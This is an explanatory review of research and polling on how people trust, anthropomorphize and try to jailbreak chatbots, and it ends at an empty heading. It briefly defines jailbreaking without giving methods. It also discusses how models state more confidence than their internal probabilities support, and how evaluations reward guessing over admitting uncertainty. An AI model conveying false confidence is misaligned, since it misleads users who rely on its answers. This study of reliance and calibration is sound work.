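# How users come to trust, anthropomorphize and circumvent conversational AI systems

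## What do trust, anthropomorphism and circumvention mean, and how are they measured?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, have reached the public only since late 2022. Researchers have mostly studied how far users believe the answers, whether they treat the program as though it had a mind, and how often they try to get answers its developer has ruled out. Psychologists and engineers were asking the first two questions about much simpler machines decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

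Each of these chatbots runs on a large language model. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes. This task doesn't test whether a sentence is true. Where the training text states a fact rarely or inconsistently, a false continuation can be more probable than the true one, according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026). Later training on human feedback reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student facing a hard exam question, because most evaluations reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Developers therefore end up with models that guess, and the wrong answers are as fluent as the right ones.

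A chatbot also gets its safety rules, the limits on what it will say or do, through further training. Developers set out these rules in written documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's document a "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), includes a few absolute limits, such as never providing significant help with a bioweapons attack. Fortune (2026) describes a training method in which the model critiques and revises its own responses against the written principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic data and rank responses. When a request conflicts with a safety rule, the chatbot usually gives a refusal, a reply that it will not do all or part of what the user asked.

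### Trust and reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well. Reliance is what a person does with the system's answer. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it and reliance by observing their behavior. Trust and reliance often don't match; someone with a deadline, for example, may paste in an answer they half doubt. The paper lists saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do among the factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on it.

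Papers use the term "reliance" differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts willingness or intent to rely as a form of reliance. Its experiment therefore measures both what participants said about relying on the system and the act of relying, which is how often they chose to use its predictions.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses these definitions and points out that researchers have neglected underreliance, which can do as much harm as overreliance.

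| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table considers only the user's final answer, but a person who accepts a right answer from a chatbot may have known it already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which addressed this with a two-step procedure in which the participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then revise. Researchers can then look only at the cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they started out right and the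 advice was wrong.

Suppose someone answers 100 questions alone and then sees a chatbot's answers. On 20 questions the person was wrong and the chatbot right, and the person switches on 15 of them, so their relative AI reliance is 75%. On another 10 the person was right and the chatbot wrong, and the person keeps their own answer on 4, so their relative self-reliance is 40%. If nothing else changes, the person gains 15 correct answers and loses 6, which raises the final score by nine. Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 of the 22 studies. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would see a success and miss that the person abandoned six of the ten correct answers that the chatbot contradicted.

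Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a user is 80% sure of each answer in a set, about 80% of them should be correct. Trust in a chatbot is calibrated when it matches the chatbot's actual record, but calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. A user who correctly believes that a chatbot gets nine answers in ten right, and so accepts all of them, is well calibrated on average but overrelies on the wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis would call this compliance, since the user cannot tell good advice from bad. That is a strict standard, and accepting everything from a very accurate system may be sensible for low-stakes questions. Still, the distinction explains why a trust rating, however carefully collected, cannot replace a measure of reliance.

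These measures also assume that an answer is simply right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues object that a chatbot's reply is often partly right, that its influence builds up over many turns of conversation, and that advice about a relationship or a career has no correct answer to check it against. They propose judging reliance by its outcome instead, so that overreliance means relying on the chatbot and not getting the result one wanted. This definition covers advice, but it would also count a user who follows sound advice and has bad luck as overrelying. They found few experiments on reliance on language models, and these mostly used true-or-false judgments of factual statements, to which the four cases in the table apply directly.

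### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, insist on separating it from humanlike design, which refers to features of the machine such as a face or a friendly tone. The person looking at the machine makes the attribution, and can do so even when the designer did not intend it.

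The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Weizenbaum (1966) described. It searched each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it with a template, and reassembled the pieces as a reply. It could turn "It seems that you hate me" into a question about what made the user think so. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords. ELIZA's main script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly feign ignorance. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for saying it. In Weizenbaum's account, ELIZA's users made the same assumption and credited the program with background knowledge and insight that they had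 supplied themselves.

Weizenbaum reported that some people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human, and he saw "a certain danger" in how little machinery it took to create the illusion of understanding. Later writers called this illusion the ELIZA effect. His paper gives no count of these people and has no comparison group, so it shows that the effect happens but not how often.

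Controlled comparisons came in the 1990s. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) presented experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* reports that participants in these experiments treated praise of others as more valid and friendlier than self-praise, and responded to different voices as if they were distinct agents. In another experiment from the same programme, people who had just worked with a computer rated its performance more highly when they answered the questions on that computer than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. They were being polite to the computer, though they firmly denied it. Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that people's dealings with computers and other media are "fundamentally social and natural".

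A person can follow social rules with a machine while believing it has no feelings to hurt, so saying "please" to a chatbot is weak evidence that the user thinks it has a mind. A survey limited to beliefs about the chatbot's mind would not measure this politeness.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three causes to explain why people anthropomorphize more in some situations than in others. The first, elicited agent knowledge, is what people know about other people, which they apply to whatever seems to fit. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can trigger this. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* explains that when a thing is hard to understand, human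 intentions offer a ready explanation. The third, sociality motivation, is the desire for company, which should make people who feel disconnected from others more prone to see a person in a machine. A chatbot plausibly engages all three, since it converses, few users can explain how it works, and it replies at any hour. The theory also makes a testable prediction that users of the same chatbot will differ in how much they anthropomorphize it.

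Mind attribution is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental states. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found that people see minds along two dimensions, experience and agency, rather than as simply more or less developed. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while agency includes self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents saw God, for example, as having much agency and little experience. They were visitors to a website who compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered all 78 pairs of characters on one mental capacity or one personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers identified the two dimensions from 2,399 completed surveys by analysing how ratings of 18 mental capacities varied together.

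Experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for only 8%, but both dimensions seem necessary because they correlated with different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm the character correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The distinction matters when wording questions about chatbots, because someone may readily grant that a chatbot reasons and plans but deny that it feels anything. If asked whether the chatbot "has a mind", that person has to guess which of the two the interviewer means.

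Anthropomorphism questionnaires also differ in what they measure. Some measure a lasting tendency to anthropomorphize anything, from cars to the weather, and others measure a reaction to one particular machine. Phillips and de Visser note that the anthropomorphism part of the Godspeed series, a widely known robot questionnaire, mixes what people attribute to the robot with how human it looks. A newer scale for AI agents counts trust as one of five components of the "anthropomorphic response", so if a study used it to show that anthropomorphism goes with trust, part of the result would be built into the measure.

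### Circumvention

Circumvention, or jailbreaking, is a user's deliberate attempt to get output that a chatbot has refused to give or that its safety rules prohibit. An attempt counts whether or not it succeeds and regardless of motive. The user may be curious about where the limits are, treat it as a game, be annoyed that the chatbot declined a harmless medical question, or intend harm. The definition excludes users who don't realize they are asking for something forbidden.

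This broad definition of circumvention will produce larger numbers than one restricted to malicious use, so the numbers should not be treated as a count of would-be criminals. Researchers have surveyed users about circumvention, but people may not admit to it or may remember it badly. Conversation records show the attempts, but researchers usually have to guess the reasons for them.

### Four kinds of evidence

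Opinion surveys are well suited to measuring how common a belief is if the sample is representative, meaning that researchers chose or weighted the respondents to match the population. Many samples are not representative. The people who answered Gray and colleagues were on average 30 years old, and the typical respondent was a white, unmarried woman with some college education. Such a sample may be adequate for studying how ideas about minds relate to each other, but not for estimating what share of the public thinks a robot feels pain. Samples of volunteers from online panels can misrepresent public attitudes to AI in particular. Surveys also record what people say about themselves, which may differ from what they do. And if people who trust chatbots more also use them more, a single survey cannot show whether trust led to use, use led to trust, or something else, such as age, affected both.

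Controlled experiments can settle questions of that kind. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, plant errors, and record who accepts them. But these experiments are often unrealistic. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks), and seven simulated the AI. Nearly half gave participants tasks unrelated to their expertise. A crowd worker also loses much less by accepting a wrong answer than a patient or lawyer might. An experiment can therefore give good evidence that a feature increases overreliance but a poor estimate of how much people overrely on AI outside the laboratory.

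Researchers can repeat a survey with the same people, which shows how individuals change, or with a new sample each year, which shows how the population changes. Both methods show the order of events, which a single survey cannot do. But people drop out, often not at random, and the chatbots change between rounds, so a rise in trust might reflect better answers or more credulous users. Few studies so far have followed reliance over time, according to Raees and Papangelis.

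Conversation logs and public posts record behaviour outside any study, without relying on memory. A log contains the question and the answer, but generally not whether the user believed the answer, checked it elsewhere or acted on it. Posts come from people who have an experience they want to share, and reports of harm have the same bias. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents, counting an entry as overreliance only when all three agreed. The yearly number of such incidents rose as AI spread, but researchers can't convert it into a rate without knowing how many people were using these systems and how many failures went unreported.

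## How much do people say they trust chatbots, and has that changed as use spread?

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. It found that 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and about a quarter used one every day. Between the two surveys, Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would have said yes to the old question but probably no to the new one, so the real rise may be larger than 16 points.

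The polling company Morning Consult also found 49% in April 2026, up from 31% in May 2024 (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). In May 2026, Elon University found a much higher figure, with 65% of adults saying they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025 (Rainie and Anderson 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). Elon found more weekly users in May than Pew found users of any kind in February, and three months of growth can't plausibly explain that gap. Differences in wording and sampling are a more likely cause, so it is safer to compare each pollster's figures with its own earlier ones. All three show a large increase when compared that way.

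Younger adults are still much more likely to use chatbots. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults under 30 used them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Among users, the most common purpose was searching for information (86%), while 42% had asked for medical advice and 20% for emotional support. News is a less common use, but it is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports from another Pew survey that 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier.

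### Trust in the answers

Polls on "trust in AI" may measure trust that its answers are accurate, trust that AI companies will behave well, or confidence that AI will be good for society. Headline writers often treat these as the same, but Americans' opinions on them have diverged since 2024.

Fewer Americans now distrust what chatbots tell them about the government, but very few trust it much. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, put the same question to about 1,000 adults in the summer of 2024 and again in the summer of 2026, asking how much they trusted information about the government from an AI chatbot. According to AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), the share with little or no trust fell from 81% to 71%, and the share with a great deal or quite a bit of trust rose from 3% to 7%. Most of the change was at the bottom of the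 scale, where "not at all" fell from 61% to 41% and "only a little" rose from 20% to 30%. Of the 15 sources on AP-NORC's list, which included podcasts, social media and the president, chatbots still had the smallest share of people who trusted them a great deal or quite a bit.

Answers to a broader question showed a similar trend. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2024 about two-thirds of adults were not very or not at all confident that AI tools provide reliable and factual information. Two years later, AP-NORC found that 49% were not very or not at all confident and 9% were extremely or very confident.

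Trust in chatbots depends heavily on the subject. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in 2024 that 54% of adults had at least a fair amount of trust in chatbots for practical tasks such as cooking, 48% for technology, 29% for health and 19% for politics. AP-NORC's question about government therefore concerns one of the subjects on which people trust chatbots least. When NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI "in general", 5% answered "a lot" and 45% "some", according to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The surveys therefore support reporting either that half of Americans trust information from AI or that one in fourteen puts much trust in information from chatbots about the government.

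People's trust in chatbots for news is closer to their trust in them for politics than for cooking. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter based on surveys in dozens of countries, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots. Even among people who used chatbots, fewer than half (44%) did, compared with 17% of those who did not use them.

People evidently use chatbots for things they don't fully trust them to do. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots think they see inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Gallup found that only a third of people who had used AI for health information or advice in the previous 30 days trusted it. People may use chatbots anyway because they are convenient, particularly if the alternative is waiting for an appointment.

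Users also have misgivings that a question about accuracy would miss. Of the 1,163 language model users in Elon's May 2026 poll, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. People can feel dependent on a chatbot whether they trust it a lot or a little. Feeling manipulated is closer to distrust, though these users may distrust the chatbot's purpose without doubting its facts. Rainie and Anderson also found that 73% of users followed AI recommendations at least sometimes, so these worries do not stop most people from acting on what they read.

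### Trust in the companies and expectations for society

Confidence in AI companies did not improve as chatbot use spread. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* reported in June 2026 on a CNN poll in which 69% trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users.

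Americans trust the government to restrain the companies even less. The share with little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, the share rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans and Republican leaners it fell from 70% to 61%. A new president took office between the surveys. Many respondents were probably judging the administration, and their experience with chatbots probably had little effect on their answers.

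More people expect AI to harm society than to help it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, 16% expected a positive one, and 31% expected both equally. In AP-NORC (2026), 52% thought AI would do more harm than good over the next decade, and 14% thought the opposite. NORC asked twice in 2025 whether AI would make American society better or worse and considered the answers stable.

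| Object of trust | Negative opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Little or no trust in chatbot information about the government (AP-NORC) | 81% (2024) | 71% (2026) |
| Answers | Not confident that AI information is reliable and factual (AP-NORC) | about two-thirds (2024) | 49% (2026) |
| Companies | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) |
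| Government | Little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively (Gottfried and colleagues) | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) |
| Society | AI will make US society worse over 20 years (NORC) | 51% (Aug 2025) | 54% (Nov 2025) |

A person can find that a chatbot answers most questions well and still expect its maker to misuse their data. In Pew's survey, 71% of respondents thought AI would make people's data less secure. Better answers might even make people more worried about AI, if those answers make it easier to imagine AI doing their jobs.

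Young adults are the clearest case of high use without optimism. They use chatbots more than any other age group, yet 48% of those under 30 expected a negative effect on society, compared with 39% of people in their thirties and forties and 35% of those 65 and over. But NORC found that 66% of daily AI users expected AI to make American society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. These findings can both be true if young people are more pessimistic than older people who use AI equally often.

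Morning Consult's tracking is less at odds with the easing of distrust in AP-NORC's polls than it first appears. The share of Americans who said they did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. The company also asks people every day whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing" and subtracts the share who distrust a brand from the share who trust it. Averaged across ten AI brands, this net score rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Laughlin summarises this as trust declining while use rises. That is right for the months since October, but the brands were still more trusted in April 2026 than at the start of the series.

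Some of the disagreement comes from the wording. "The right thing" refers to conduct, so the brand scores belong with the questions about companies. Laughlin notes that the downturn coincided with news of layoffs attributed to AI, mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. These have little bearing on whether a chatbot gets facts right. The dates also matter, because AP-NORC has readings only for 2024 and 2026 and would miss a peak in between. Trust in the answers could have fallen since late 2025 and still be higher than in 2024.

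Brands also varied widely around the average. Over the year to April 2026, Google's Gemini gained 6 points of net trust while Elon Musk's xAI lost 5.5, and net trust fell for seven of the ten brands. On average, 58% of respondents chose "don't know" or "no opinion" for a given brand, which keeps the net scores close to zero. The scores could change considerably as more people form opinions.

### Politicians, and other countries

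In an international survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) in 2025, 58% of people trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives, according to CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*. People trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. CIP held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues that year, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries in total. The 58% figure depends as much on people's views of politicians as on their views of chatbots, since someone can distrust both but distrust politicians more. CIP also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, and 37% agreed. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* overstates this minority view by attributing it to "the global public".

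The Global Dialogues also show that people outside the United States trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. About 55% trusted chatbots and 34% trusted AI companies. CIP asked whether chatbots would act in people's best interests, but asked whether companies would do what is right. This difference in wording may explain part of the 21-point gap, but probably not all of it.

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI by international standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on a spring 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. In that poll, 59% thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024, though 52% said such products made them nervous. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore and 31% in the United States, the lowest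 of all. Wording and sampling matter here too. In a Pew survey the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively.

Morning Consult's scores for ChatGPT vary just as widely. Its net trust in early 2026 was 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India, 21 in Japan, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. In the year to April 2026, net trust rose in 12 of 15 countries and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. In Japan, ChatGPT's share of users grew by about 15 points over that year, and Laughlin reports that trust grew too. Rising use has therefore coincided with worsening opinion mainly in some English-speaking countries, so American polls are a poor guide to trends elsewhere.

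A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, also in the AI Index, found similar differences between countries in the workplace. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI in their jobs, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it, and between 40% and 48% trusted it. The survey was online, and respondents in Nigeria were more urban and more educated than the population, so the levels are probably too high for some emerging economies. The differences between countries remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

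### Does using chatbots make people trust them?

Almost every survey that compares users with non-users finds more trust among users. In NORC's survey, which has the most detailed figures, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of those who never used it. NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other. That may well be true, but a single survey cannot rule out that people who already trusted AI were simply quicker to take it up.

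Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) provides direct evidence of this self-selection. Among non-users, 45% said distrust of the answers' accuracy was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, and another 30% said it was a minor one. The Reuters Institute also favours this explanation for news. It argues that getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, so people who don't trust chatbots can easily avoid it, whereas they run into news on social media whether they trust it or not. In its data, trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, as this explanation would predict.

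Other characteristics could also produce the link. NORC found more trust among men, graduates and people with higher incomes. Men and graduates also used AI more, and in Pew's data so did people with higher incomes. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, adjusted for age, gender, education, employment, urban or rural residence and years of internet use. People who trusted AI more still used it more often, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust, but trust accounted for only about 9% of the variation in frequency of use. Adjusting for these characteristics cannot show whether trust or use came first.

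*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, in which direct exposure to generative AI made people's attitudes towards it more positive. This is the best evidence here that use itself has some effect. It does not show how much of the gap between users and non-users comes from use, and a favourable attitude to the technology is not the same as trust in its answers. The effect of a first encounter also may not last. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust more often rose after first use and fell after extended use.

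NORC found that between April and November 2025, the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%, while the share who used it daily grew from 14% to 21%. If everyone who moved into a different usage group took on that group's November level of trust, the spread of use alone would have raised the share of all adults who trust AI's information from 43% to 50% in those seven months. If people instead kept the opinions they already had, that share would not have risen. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data are compatible with either possibility.

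The possible effect is much smaller for news, because few people use chatbots for it. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Even if using chatbots for news caused the entire 27-point difference in trust between users and non-users, that increase would raise trust in the whole population by less than one point.

New users can also bring down the average among users without anyone losing trust. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 35 of the 50 who use chatbots trust the answers (70%), as do 15 of the 50 who don't (30%). Then ten non-users start using a chatbot, and five of them are people who already trusted the answers. Now 40 of the 60 users trust the answers (67%), as do 10 of the 40 non-users (25%). The percentage has fallen in both groups, even though nobody has changed their mind and 50 of the 100 still trust chatbots. A pollster who published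 only the figure for users could wrongly report that people were losing trust in chatbots as they got to know them.

Something like this has plausibly been happening, since the first people to take up a technology are usually its enthusiasts. Pollsters could check by asking users when they started and comparing newer users with earlier ones. To separate the effect of use from self-selection, researchers could measure how much a large group of non-users trust chatbots, wait for some of them to start, and compare their later trust with that of people who began at the same level but didn't start. If trust leads to use, the people who start should have been more trusting at the outset. If use also builds trust, their trust should then rise by more than that of the people who stayed away. Both could be true, and the same data would show how much each contributes. It would be better still to offer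 access or training to a randomly chosen part of the group, because people who start on their own may differ in ways that no questionnaire picks up, such as having a friend who recommends chatbots.

Pew's data on non-users suggest that self-selection will get stronger. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and only 5% thought it very or extremely likely. If the more trusting non-users start using chatbots first, those who remain will be increasingly hard to persuade, and the gap between users and non-users could widen even if chatbots don't change anyone's opinion any further.

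But this reshuffling cannot explain AP-NORC's result, because its polls covered all adults, and in the example above the total stayed at 50 throughout. Distrust fell by ten points in the whole population, so a fair number of people must have changed their minds. Their own use of chatbots may have persuaded them, or the answers may have improved enough between 2024 and 2026 that even people who rarely used chatbots heard better things about them.

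## Why do people believe fluent answers that are wrong?

Wrong answers are as fluent as right ones, so readers who don't know the subject can't easily tell them apart by the prose. Researchers study what people rely on instead by showing them answers known to be right or wrong, varying the length or tone, and recording how much people believe each answer.

### Readers' confidence and the model's own

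Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed of these experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 US residents and three models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and PaLM 2 from Google. They first measured how confident each model was in its own answers, which they call model confidence and which an ordinary chat doesn't show. For multiple-choice exam questions, they used the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to the letter it chose, relative to the other three letters. For trivia questions, they showed GPT-4o mini its own short answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

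They then picked about 340 questions for each model, spread as evenly as possible from low to high model confidence. The selection included many questions that the models tended to get wrong, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set, PaLM 2 on 50% and GPT-4o mini on 63%. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The participants were not shown the model's confidence.

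The calibration and discrimination gaps compare readers' estimates of the probability that an answer is right with the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much less closely the readers' estimates match the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is how much less well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

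$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ the number of groups and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in group $m$. The average confidence in that group is $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of its answers that are correct is $\text{acc}(B_m)$. Suppose a reader rates 20 answers, of which 11 are right:

| Reader's confidence | Answers | Correct | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
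|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 (60%) | 0.30 | 10/20 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 6 | 3 (50%) | 0.20 | 6/20 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 4 | 2 (50%) | 0.20 | 4/20 | 0.04 |

The error is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.25, where zero would be perfect. The reader was too confident about the first 16 answers and not confident enough about the last four, and both mistakes add to the total.

A reader who gave each of the 20 answers a 55% chance of being right would have a calibration error of zero, because 11 were right, but would not have distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones. The researchers therefore measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The reader in the table scores 0.55, if ties count as half.

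The measured values were as follows. The last column comes from later experiments, in which the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** (lower is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
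| **AUC** (higher is better) | | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. The models' own confidence was a much better guide and could have warned readers, but the explanations conveyed little of it. Readers greatly overestimated the accuracy of the two models that answered exam questions, but on the trivia questions their calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's own.

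The choice of questions also makes readers look more overconfident than they might be in everyday use. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right before the researchers narrowed them down to a set on which it got 63%. A participant who expected 80% accuracy would have been close to the model's score on the original questions but 17 points too high on the narrower set. The discrimination result doesn't have this problem, because overestimating every answer's chance of being right by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged.

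Participants who saw exam questions also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, less often than the model, which was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Longer answers and more confident ones

In a second experiment, 179 other participants saw explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence with three lengths. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one 34, while the bare statements of confidence and answer had about nine.

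Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that Steyvers and colleagues attribute to chance. They conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy.

A small workshop study with a newer model suggests that the effect of length may be less regular. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged 15 answers by GPT-5 to critical-thinking questions. The researchers had reversed the conclusion of seven answers but left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch. Participants caught an estimated 54% of these errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But each figure depends on a handful of questions,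 and the errors in the medium-length answers may simply have been easier to see. The longest answer had only 150 words, which is short for a chatbot.

How sure the answer sounds has a clearer effect. For all three models in Steyvers and colleagues' study, readers were least confident in "not sure" explanations and most confident in "sure" ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many such phrases in a simulated trivia task, without real model output. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on answers that began with the neutral "I would answer it's" as often as on the "fairly sure" ones.

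If readers respond so readily to these phrases, a chatbot could use them to convey its own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, with "not sure" for low confidence and "sure" for high. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, as the table shows. Another 81 participants, who read explanations reworded by a different method, showed the same pattern.

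However, no participant used a chatbot that worked like this, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, both still better than with the default explanations. Participants had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve.

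### Are newer models better at conveying doubt?

All three models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication with current ones. Recent work has instead tested models' confidence without human readers, which at least shows whether that confidence contains useful information.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that confidence signals typically separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were already within that range. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to discard more than half of its correct ones.

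Those signals include internal probabilities, which users don't see. The confidence a model states may be less informative. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models and found that the newer ones were not always better calibrated. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six leading models, stated confidence gave no useful indication of whether an answer was right. It tested only one narrow task, so the result may not hold for ordinary factual questions.

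Training on human feedback may partly explain how a model can assign a low internal probability to an answer and still write a confident defence of it. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, which such training would encourage. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Their data offer at most indirect support for either explanation.

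### Hedges and highlighted words

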